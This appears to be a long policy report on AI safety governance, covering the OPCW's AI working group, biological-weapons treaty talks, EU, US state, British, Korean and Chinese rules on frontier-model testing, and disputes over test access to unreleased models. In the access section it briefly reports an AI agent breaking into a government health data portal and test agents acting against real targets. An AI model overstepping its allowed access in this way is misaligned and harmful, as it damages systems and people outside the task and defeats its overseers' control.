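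The OPCW also has formal ties to nearly every government. It implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Network, by comparison, has ten members. Each state in the Convention must designate a national authority to deal with the OPCW, so a country without an AI institute probably still has an office that knows which local companies handle dangerous chemicals. In November 2025, more than 200 delegates from 141 of these states attended the authorities' annual meeting, where AI was one of the main topics.

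Under the Convention, any toxic chemical that someone uses to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a banned chemical weapon, whatever its origin or method of production. The Director-General explained this in March 2026, after five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin first found in frogs. The same rule would cover a new poison designed by an AI model, so governments don't need a new treaty to ban one, though they may still have trouble detecting it.

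### What the OPCW's experts found

In December 2024 the Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI under the Scientific Advisory Board, which advises him on technical developments. The group had until the end of 2025 to study what AI meant for the Convention. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and included board members, academics and people from the technology and chemical industries. The United States and the European Union helped pay for the work, and China, which doesn't belong to the Network, hosted one of the three main meetings. The members agreed on their findings by consensus and published them in March 2026 as OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

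Making a chemical weapon has usually required long practical experience as well as ingredients, equipment and suppliers. The group found that AI tools can now do some of the planning that used to depend on that experience. Someone with a plan would still need the ingredients, but the group was also concerned about automated laboratories. "Cloud laboratories" carry out experiments that customers submit over the internet, and in "self-driving" laboratories software also decides which experiment to try next. Customers of these laboratories might never buy or handle a chemical themselves, so authorities that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of the customers' activity.

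The group worked from 26 presentations and published research, so its findings are informed judgements about what could happen, not measurements of uplift. In one well-known study it cites, researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model, which then proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The study shows why lists of known chemicals offer limited protection, although it does not show that the molecules are as toxic as predicted or that anyone could make them. The group believes that thousands of substances related to known chemical weapons could be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. It wants the OPCW to use the same kind of software to look for them before an attacker does.

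The group made 16 recommendations under five headings.

| Heading | Number | Main proposals | Use to a national agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 2 | Follow developments in AI and automated laboratories through regular assessments, expert meetings and exercises | Early notice of new tools, if the OPCW shares what it learns |
| Outreach and engagement | 4 | List the companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis; work with developers and journals; draw up indicators of misuse | Knowing which suppliers check their customers, and what signs to look for |
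| Verification | 3 | Use AI to process states' declarations, find inconsistencies and identify chemicals | Mostly indirect |
| Organisational readiness and training | 5 | Hire AI specialists, build a secure chatbot, train inspectors with simulations, search for unknown threats | Mostly indirect, apart from warnings about new substances |
| Capacity building | 2 | Teach national officials to recognise misuse; pair countries experienced in AI with others | Training and practical help |

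The eight recommendations on verification and readiness mainly concern the OPCW's own use of AI. The list of suppliers would be more useful to a regulator, since the group wants it to highlight tools that anyone can use without an identity check. The group also suggested safeguards that suppliers could adopt, such as checking customers' identities, blocking attempts to design banned chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. It took the idea for these tests partly from Pannu and colleagues, who had proposed them for biological models.

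### Could a list of warning signs reveal misuse?

The proposal closest to shared threat assessment is a list of indicators that would help authorities in member states recognise the misuse of AI, whether deliberate or accidental. The group gave four examples:

- acquiring or making toxic or controlled chemicals without a legitimate reason;
- unusual patterns of questions on platforms that plan chemical synthesis;
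- anonymous access for sensitive questions;
- rapid development of new precursors, the chemicals from which others are made.

OPCW staff might develop the list in workshops with national experts, and the group wanted them to keep it up to date. In its discussion of indicators, the group cites the second draft of NIST's misuse guidance, so American advice reached an international weapons body while still in draft.

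National authorities already monitor purchases of certain chemicals, but normally only the company that runs a planning platform can see what its users ask. An authority that received the list would therefore also need a way to get reports from companies. If someone downloads an open tool and runs it privately, nobody else can see what they ask.

It would also have to cope with false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people use a chemistry platform and ten of them intend harm. If one sign flagged eight of the ten but also 1% of everyone else, the authority would have about 1,008 names, only eight of them people who intend harm. If it also required a second, independent and equally accurate sign, it would have about 16 names, including six of the ten, and would miss the other four. The list would be better for choosing which cases to examine than as evidence against anyone. A drug company that studies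 toxic molecules to avoid them, and hides its identity to protect trade secrets, could show two of the four signs.

A detailed public list would also tell attackers what to avoid. The OPCW could give the details only to national authorities, since it already has a system for handling confidential information.

### What the OPCW has done since

Publishing the recommendations did not make them OPCW policy. On 10 March 2026 the Director-General told the Executive Council, which oversees the organisation's work between annual conferences, that the Scientific Advisory Board still had to adopt the report and he then had to endorse it. At that meeting the council heard a briefing on the group's work and statements from delegations including the United States, China and Russia. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records no decision on the subject. In *Statement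 of the European Union*, Attas (2026) welcomed the findings, called for experts to monitor AI continuously, and offered more voluntary funding.

The board's next session was due on 5–8 May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). It is unclear whether the board adopted the report then or whether the workshops on indicators have taken place. In their slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss, the board's secretary, and Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, left political considerations to the Director-General and member states.

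Sabrina Dallafior took office as Director-General of the OPCW in July. In October, the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* called on states to update the verification system in light of new technology, including through a review conference in 2028. In November, Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, added that AI could help with verification but might also change the nature and prevalence of the threat. Changes to inspections may therefore take years, but OPCW staff could circulate a list of indicators much sooner because that requires no change to the treaty.

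### A treaty without an organisation

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW, no inspectors and no formal verification system. A small support unit in Geneva helps run its meetings. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen it. One of the group's main proposals is a standing mechanism for scientific advice. Experts would serve in a personal capacity and could form temporary groups on particular subjects, and AI would be an obvious one. States would receive a report each year.

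At the working group's session in August 2026, the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, cited reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that these abilities might grow faster than the collective capacity to understand their governance and prevent misuse. The delegates then spent most of the week on wording, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports, which begin with CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end they had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93.5% of the draft text. But the group works by consensus, and no state has to stand by any part of the text unless all of them accept the whole. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States objected to several passages in August.

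The group's last session was scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The chair wanted that conference to be able to put some decisions into effect immediately, because those decisions might otherwise have to wait until the next one, in 2032. Taking part is difficult for small countries, several of which had only one delegate in the room most of the time and could not follow all the parallel negotiations.

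### What experts have proposed instead

Independent experts from some of the same countries had found it easier to agree. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of talks between American, Chinese and other specialists, and organisations in China, the United States, Russia, India and Europe endorsed it that December. "AIxBio" is shorthand for the combination of AI and biology. The document contains 20 recommendations, including:

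- Each government should name an official technical contact on AI and biological risks for other governments, and one to connect its own security, health and AI agencies. The same office could presumably do both.
- Safety tests for the most dangerous biological abilities should become routine, and governments should work out what to do when a test finds one.
- Evaluators should test how models, robots and other tools work together, as well as each model separately.
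- Testers should use safe substitutes if confirming a danger in the laboratory could mean creating a dangerous organism.
- States should consider giving the Biological Weapons Convention a source of scientific support on AI.

Unlike NIST's misuse draft, this advice covers specialised biological models as well as general ones, but only for harms that could have a global impact. It sets no thresholds. Much of it depends on the phrase "capabilities of concern", which the glossary does not define and which NIST had already dropped from the main text of its draft after criticism.

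Governments may disagree on points their experts have agreed on. The recommendations, which several American organisations endorsed, cite the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct, as a useful precedent. Eight months later in Geneva, the American delegation proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned those guidelines, while China insisted on wording at least as strong as "acknowledge".

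The World Health Organization (WHO) mainly contributes definitions to these proposals. INHR took its definitions of biosafety and biosecurity from WHO's *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*. It then extended biosafety to cover harm from an AI model's errors, and biosecurity to cover theft of a model's files. A health ministry that already uses WHO's terms could adopt these extensions without learning a new vocabulary, though WHO did not write them.

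Some experts would like WHO to do more. In 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, brought together about 25 specialists alongside the Paris AI summit. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, they suggested using WHO and UN institutes to find focal points for work across sectors. They also supported "if-then" rules, which set in advance how to respond if a risk reaches a given threshold, and coalitions of willing countries, which would not need everyone's consent.

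### A common way to report biological tests

NTI also runs the AIxBio Global Forum, whose technical groups bring together AI companies, academics and biosecurity organisations. Two of these groups, with more than 50 experts between them, met in autumn 2024. According to Teran, a consultant to NTI, one group considered how to record what people do with biological design tools, so that companies that make DNA to order could better judge a customer's intentions. The other called for standard ways to evaluate models and for third-party evaluations.

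In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, an organisation based in China and Singapore, launched another group for people who design or run tests of AI models' biological abilities. NTI plans to include organisations from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. The group will compare published methods, agree on terms and propose a minimum reporting baseline, the least an evaluator should disclose with a result. Without a baseline, readers may think a difference in scores comes from the model when it comes from the test, as with the invented scores of 20% and 89% in the hacking example.

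The group also intends to separate a test's findings about capability from conclusions about risk, which require further evidence, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. If reports separate them, a regulator can accept a foreign test result and still make its own judgement of the danger, much as OECD members do with chemical safety data. This could be especially useful between countries that distrust each other's political judgements but can check each other's methods.

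The baseline will be voluntary. NTI did not name the participating organisations in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the leading developers or government institutes have joined. The Network has not agreed on a report template. If it adopted this baseline, evaluators in China could report in the same format as Network members without China joining. If it wrote a different template, evaluators would have to choose one or fill in both.

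### What a national regulator can use

A regulator in a country without an AI institute might learn that a new model is good at planning chemical syntheses. The country's authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention may know whether planning has ever been the main obstacle for attackers, or whether most fail later, when they try to obtain ingredients or make enough of the substance. It can also warn local suppliers and ask the OPCW for advice. This help would make a foreign AI institute's test score much more useful to the regulator.

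The OPCW cannot test the model for the regulator. Its experts acknowledge that it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though they think it could contribute to certification standards. The Convention gives OPCW inspectors no right to examine a developer's model, and they depend on member states to start many investigations. The Director-General told the council in March that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, so they are unlikely to have more freedom to investigate suspicious questions on a chemistry platform.

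The OPCW is also short of money. Late payments by member states forced it to draw €3 million from its working capital in 2025, and the Director-General warned that rising costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the 210 industrial inspections planned for 2026. The OPCW would have to pay for AI specialists from the same budget or rely on donors such as the European Union.

Slowness may be the most serious limitation. The previous Director-General announced the working group in July 2024, and its recommendations appeared 20 months later. A regulator with a few weeks before a model's release cannot wait that long. It can use the treaty bodies for knowledge that changes slowly, such as where weapon-makers tend to fail and whom to call in another country, and get its test results from an AI institute. The chemical authority and the AI testers need to know each other before an emergency,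 so a government has good reason to appoint the contact that INHR recommends, and it can do so without waiting for consensus in Geneva.

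## How does shared guidance become a national safeguard?

A developer can ignore the Network's testing guidance, or the OPCW experts' advice on checking customers, without breaking the law. A government that wants more than voluntary compliance can cite such guidance in a law or official code, turn it into a technical standard, write it into a contract or testing agreement, or have one agency pass it to others as advice.

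Governments already use all four routes. The EU's code of practice mentions the Network by name. CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers. Australia's institute republished the Network's guidance for its own evaluators and businesses.

The clearest example of a standard comes from cybersecurity. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which built on the joint guidelines the NCSC had led in 2023. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the British code later that year. The advice also became easier to check. General advice to study likely attacks became part of a set of 13 principles, which ETSI broke down into provisions an auditor can check one at a time. The specification is still voluntary, but a hospital can require it in a contract, and a supplier that doesn't meet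 it would then be in breach.

A legislature can also cite international standards without requiring anyone to follow them, or copy the substance of a document without naming it. Finding out how far national safeguards have a common source therefore requires comparing the texts.

### Europe's duty to test well

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. The European Commission says these duties apply to a small number of providers of the most advanced models. Those providers can use the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply, though signing the code is voluntary and following it is not conclusive proof. Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only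 the safety chapter.

The Code refers to the Network only as a source of information about risks, not testing methods. When signatories list the risks a model might pose, they must consider relevant information from initiatives such as the Network, provided the EU's AI Office has endorsed the initiative for that purpose. The Code could not have cited the Network's guidance on automated tests, which appeared a year later.

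They did reach similar conclusions about what makes a test good. Under the Code, evaluations must have three qualities:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test. Developers can show it by using enough questions, keeping those questions out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions and reading what the model actually did.
- *External validity* means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Developers can show it by recording how the test differs from the real world.
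- *Reproducibility* means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Developers can show it by giving these materials securely to the AI Office.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help a gang attack a hospital's network. A test with only ten questions would have weak internal validity. If the imitation network had no alarms, external validity would be weak, because real alarms might stop the gang. And if the developer did not record how many attempts it allowed, nobody could reproduce the result.

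The Code is stricter about testing effort than the Network's guidance. Testers must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers in the risk scenario could. The Network lets the evaluator choose the number of attempts, but a signatory to the Code would have to work out how many attempts those attackers could make and run at least that many.

Signatories must also use methods that are at least "state of the art", so new techniques can become required without an amendment to the Code. But the Code's glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a developer that fully followed the Network's *Best Practice* might still not satisfy the AI Office.

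Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report must explain how the signatory elicited the model's abilities and scored its answers, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. With this material, the office could discover, for example, that a low score came from counting cheating as failure.

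The Code is more specific about theft than most of the cybersecurity agencies' joint advice. Developers must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download, since stealing them would give a thief little that was new.

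The duties in the AI Act have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

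### Why the EU still relies on a code

The EU intends technical standards to eventually take over much of this work. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard, their experts draft it, and national standards bodies vote on it. Once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it has met the corresponding legal duties. This gives companies more certainty than the Code can.

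The Commission's main request to CEN and CENELEC on AI concerned "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, and the work ran late. The request did not cover tests of whether a general-purpose model could help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon. There still seems to be no European standard for such tests, so the Code serves in place of one for now.

Signatories to the Code may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions. If one of NIST's "zero drafts" on testing became an international standard, an American method could therefore enter European practice without a treaty or a new EU law. The experts on standards committees may influence the final method as much as the diplomats who sign joint statements do. But committees take years, and a detailed standard could be out of date by the time companies adopt it.

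### Testing by agreement in the United States

The US government has no comparable law on pre-release testing and relies instead on agreements with developers. CAISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

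Under these agreements, CAISI can examine models before and after release, including in classified settings. It works with the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members come from across the federal government and include specialists in weapons and intelligence as well as AI. They take part in tests and comment on them. For example, an institute might find on its own that a model answers questions about nuclear material correctly, but need a weapons specialist to judge whether the answers matter.

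A test becomes a safeguard only if the developer acts on it. CAISI tells the company what it found, and the company may then strengthen its filters or delay the release. CAISI describes the results as "voluntary product improvements" and has announced no power to stop a release. In its announcement, CAISI refers to the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan but cites no international method. Methods have mostly passed from CAISI's draft into the Network's guidance, rather than the reverse.

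### Three states copy one another

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and set up a working group to propose an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The new law leaves out the third-party audits that earlier proposals included, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

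New York then rewrote its law to bring it closer to California's and delayed enforcement until January 2027, as explained in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026. Its bill had passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian law, shares much of its wording with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. The total includes later training, so a model first trained with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations and then improved with another 2 × 10²⁵ would exceed the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ in total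 would be subject to the European duties but to none of these state laws.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks and chooses safeguards. It must also publish a summary of its assessment when it releases a new model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must contain | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject | How it "approaches" each subject, from 2028 |
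| Outside evaluators | Disclose how far they took part | Disclose how far they took part | Disclose how far they took part; hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What a suitable federal rule could replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The state's duties, where the federal rule covers them and includes audits |

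*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) treats the laws in California, New York and Illinois as a common model for state regulation, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are fair, because a company can use almost the same framework in all three states but faces different deadlines for reporting incidents. After learning of an incident, it has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California.

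### What the state laws take from shared guidance

None of the three laws specifies which tests developers must run or names a document from the Network. They require a large developer to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could satisfy California's wording by describing in general terms the documents it considered. That would be harder in New York, which requires detail.

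Once a developer makes a specific promise, though, it may have to keep it. For example, a developer that follows the Network's recommendation and writes in its framework that it will keep a fifth of its test questions unseen until the final test has turned international advice into a commitment. If a large developer fails to follow its own framework in New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, so the public could learn less from an enforceable framework than from a voluntary one.

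Akerman, another law firm, pointed out that neither California nor New York yet had a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. Illinois added an annual audit to check this. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and be able to draw on experts in AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

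The audit checks compliance, so an auditor could find that a developer ran every test it had promised without assessing whether they were any good. The auditor would need a benchmark to judge the tests' quality, such as the Network's guidance, but the Illinois General Assembly did not tell auditors to use it.

The states' definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some of the harms that concern the institutes. It covers single incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. An incident involving weapons can count if the model gives a human attacker expert-level help, but in a cyber attack the model must act without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directs a model step by step to break into a hospital's computer systems, the attack appears to fall outside the definition regardless of how many patients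 die, unless the model also escapes its user's or developer's control. The EU code covers models that enable people to carry out large, sophisticated cyber attacks, so a developer might have to assess this danger in Europe but not under the three state laws.

The states also exclude risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. This resembles marginal risk in NIST's misuse draft, although none of the laws cites it. The exclusion is easy to apply to a recipe in a library book, but harder to apply to a model that answers follow-up questions and corrects a beginner's mistakes, because public sources of the same information don't provide that help.

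California's law may move closer to other countries' rules over time. From January 2027, the state's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's main definitions, and must consider thresholds in international standards. It must also align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose, so if federal and international definitions conflict, the federal one would probably prevail.

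Under the law Illinois passed, only federal rules can substitute for the state's own. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have let a developer with a similar safety protocol meet one of the bill's duties by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements.

### Britain and Australia work through advice

Britain has no law on frontier AI, so UK AISI relies on developers to let it test their models, and they decide what to do with the results. Much of its influence on safeguards comes through other parts of government, particularly the NCSC. UK AISI can measure whether a model finds software flaws, while the NCSC sees real attacks and can judge whether difficulty finding flaws is what limits criminals. In May 2025 the NCSC published its own assessment of how AI would change the cyber threat by 2027. It expected AI to make parts of cyber intrusions more effective, and warned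 of a gap between organisations that could keep up and those that could not.

The British government can also bring AI into ordinary planning through its National Risk Register, which sets out the main emergencies the country should prepare for, such as a cyber attack on the health service. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each emergency, then rate its likelihood and impact from one to five. In the 2023 edition, the government treated AI itself as a *chronic risk*, a continuing problem that could make several emergencies more likely.

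The register could help translate an AI institute's findings for people who plan hospital services. Suppose officials put the chance of the worst-case attack at 4%, and UK AISI and the NCSC estimate that a new model raises it to 6%. On the scale used in the 2023 register, the likelihood rating would rise from three to four, because the boundary is at 5%. A rise from 6% to 20% would leave the rating unchanged, so planners also need the figures behind the ratings. The register is revised every year or two, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to release a model next week. Its categories also reflect British conditions, so another country could borrow the method but would have to write its own cases.

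Australia also relies mainly on advice. The government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, and in its National AI Plan the following month it chose to build on existing laws. The new institute has passed on the Network's evaluation guidance, which is the most direct national use of a Network document so far. Australia also has an agreement to work with the United Kingdom on AI. This can help the new institute learn from an older one, but it puts no duty on developers.

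Passing on a document is quick and keeps the wording the same everywhere, but nobody has to report whether they used it. For example, an Australian ministry could run a test without recording the number of attempts, and the institute might never find out.

### South Korea and China

South Korea, a member of the Network, has a binding law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest systems, with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The Act also gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis.

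The Act's threshold matches the American states', and its duties follow the same order as most international guidance. It does not make the Network's methods compulsory, though the ministry could do so later through detailed rules. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. A large developer would probably worry more about an order to correct a problem than about the fine.

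China does not belong to the Network, but its official list of AI dangers resembles those in other countries' guidance. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Both list cyber attacks and AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as risks, and the second gives more attention to loss of control. The committee presented the first version as a way to carry out China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, not the Bletchley Declaration, which China had also endorsed. The overlap therefore does not show that China copied other countries' guidance.

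The framework is advisory. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly concern the content that publicly available services generate. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A national standard sets out how to test such services, including how often they should refuse forbidden questions. These tests focus largely on content the government considers illegal or politically harmful, so a model could pass them and still be good at finding flaws in hospital software.

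| Instrument | Binding or not | Shared source | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, but it helps to show compliance with binding law | Cites the Network on risks; similar ideas about good tests | The AI Office; outside evaluators in most cases |
| ETSI's AI security specification | Only if a law or contract demands it | Derived from the joint guidelines of 2023 | Buyers and auditors |
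| CAISI's testing agreements | No developer has to sign one | None cited; follows US policy | CAISI and other federal agencies |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Mentions international standards but names none | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Largely copies California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general |
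| Illinois's Safety Measures Act | Yes; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Largely copies California, and adds audits | Independent auditors; the state's emergency agency and attorney general |
| UK AISI's tests | No | UK AISI helped to write the Network's guidance | UK AISI, with the NCSC on cyber risks |
| Australia's evaluation guidance | No | Passes on the Network's text | Nobody |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, with small fines | Same threshold as the American states; similar steps | The science ministry |
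| China's governance framework | No; separate rules for public services are binding | China's own initiative; similar list of harms | The internet regulator, under the binding rules |

### Must an outsider test the model before release?

Among these instruments, only the EU code sets a general expectation that independent specialists will test a model for dangerous abilities before it goes on sale. The drafters softened this expectation. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports that, in the first draft, developers were to ensure enough independent expert testing, "such as by the AI Office". The final text does not give the AI Office this role, though the Commission can use its own legal powers to evaluate a model. The final text also contains two exemptions.

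One exception covers a developer that looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. It may go ahead without them but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Searching and then testing would therefore take about eight weeks, so a developer that started a month before release could not do both properly.

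The other exemption is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and its developer must have no reason to expect a material rise in risk. This avoids repeating costly tests after a small update. But the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in ability, and a model assessed this way could apparently serve as the reference for the next, so small increases could add up. The developer must still check each time that there is no new risk scenario.

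After a model is released, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model falls under the second exemption. Signatories may not use their disclosure procedures to delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would increase the danger. A government institute that missed the chance to test a model before release could still learn a good deal from these findings.

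In the United States, the same developer could decline CAISI's invitation and release its model. In all three states it would have to disclose how far third parties had taken part in its assessment, but it could truthfully report that none had. The Illinois auditor would later check whether the company had followed its framework. In Britain and Australia, outsiders can test a model before release only if the developer consents. South Korea's law relies on the developer's own assessment and report. China's authorities review many public services before launch, but their binding rules do not establish an independent test of whether a model could help with weapons or hacking.

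A single good test could still serve several of these systems. Suppose UK AISI had four weeks with a model, including a version without safeguards, and wrote a full report. If UK AISI met the Code's conditions on expertise and independence, the developer could use the report in Europe, mention it in its California and New York disclosures, and show it to the Illinois auditor as evidence of having kept a promise to use outside testers. Each authority would be free to disagree with the report's conclusions.

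A developer that wanted to do the work only once would have most reason to design the test around the European requirements, since they are the most detailed. CSET thought the Code might shape global expectations in this way. The effect would depend on whether the developer wanted to sell in Europe and whether the institute was free to share its findings.

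## What keeps agencies from sharing models, findings and methods?

Several governments can use the same test report only if the institute doing the testing gets the model in time and is allowed to share what it learns. In the autumn of 2026, UK AISI lost early access to some American models for several weeks. CAISI, its American counterpart, had already been ordered to stop publishing its model assessments. Even institutes that keep their access have to hide some findings from attackers, and their governments want different things from the tests.

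### Access that rests on goodwill

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it tests under voluntary agreements. The agreements still seemed secure in June 2026, when a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of the few bodies with early access to both Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's newest models at the time.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, which gives cyber defenders controlled access to models that are good at hacking. UK AISI did not receive it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that comparable American organisations received the model, and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch.

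On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported.

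*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap may have been longer, since UK AISI had already gone without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico's story appeared. The loss of access may also have been narrower than the headlines suggested, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and ministers never confirmed any wider loss. Narayan did not list every model under test, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

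The American argument for delaying access is worth taking seriously. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review each model and secure US systems before American partners received it. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software will also find them in the software that American government departments and power companies run. Until the owners repair those flaws, each additional organisation with the model increases the risk that its discoveries will leak. Giving models to testers is especially risky because they often get versions with few safeguards, and tests can go wrong. The day before Politico's story, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. UK AISI's agents had also acted against real targets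 in a few test runs.

But this argument supports only a short head start, long enough to make urgent repairs. It is also weaker when the partner is a close ally that runs much of the same software and has to repair the same flaws. Delay also hurts the United States, because British testers find problems that others miss. The developers' own reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI discovered, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The official's second reason for the policy was "Because they're American companies". More careful work by British testers would not address that reason, because it concerns ownership.

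The September dispute followed two American interventions in June that affected customers as well as testers. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate them from other users, so it disabled both models for all customers until 30 June. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

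Shared assessment is fragile because access to models is voluntary, and better methods cannot fix that. In September, American organisations had Mythos 5.1, while Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5. Even if the American organisations, ENISA and UK AISI had all followed the Network's testing guidance exactly, they could not have compared findings on Anthropic's latest model, because only the Americans had it. When an institute loses access, the loss also affects countries with no testing agreement of their own, which learn about unreleased models mainly from what the British or the Americans choose to pass on. An institute that could lose its access next month also has some reason to avoid annoying the developer or the developer's government.

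Parliament could give UK AISI a right to test models, much as the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand access. But if an American export order conflicted with the British law, the company would have to break one or the other. Legal power can also reduce developers' goodwill towards an institute. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. RUSI wants common standards for who gets access, of what kind and when. A government could still put pressure on a company, but the company could cite the standards when it resisted.

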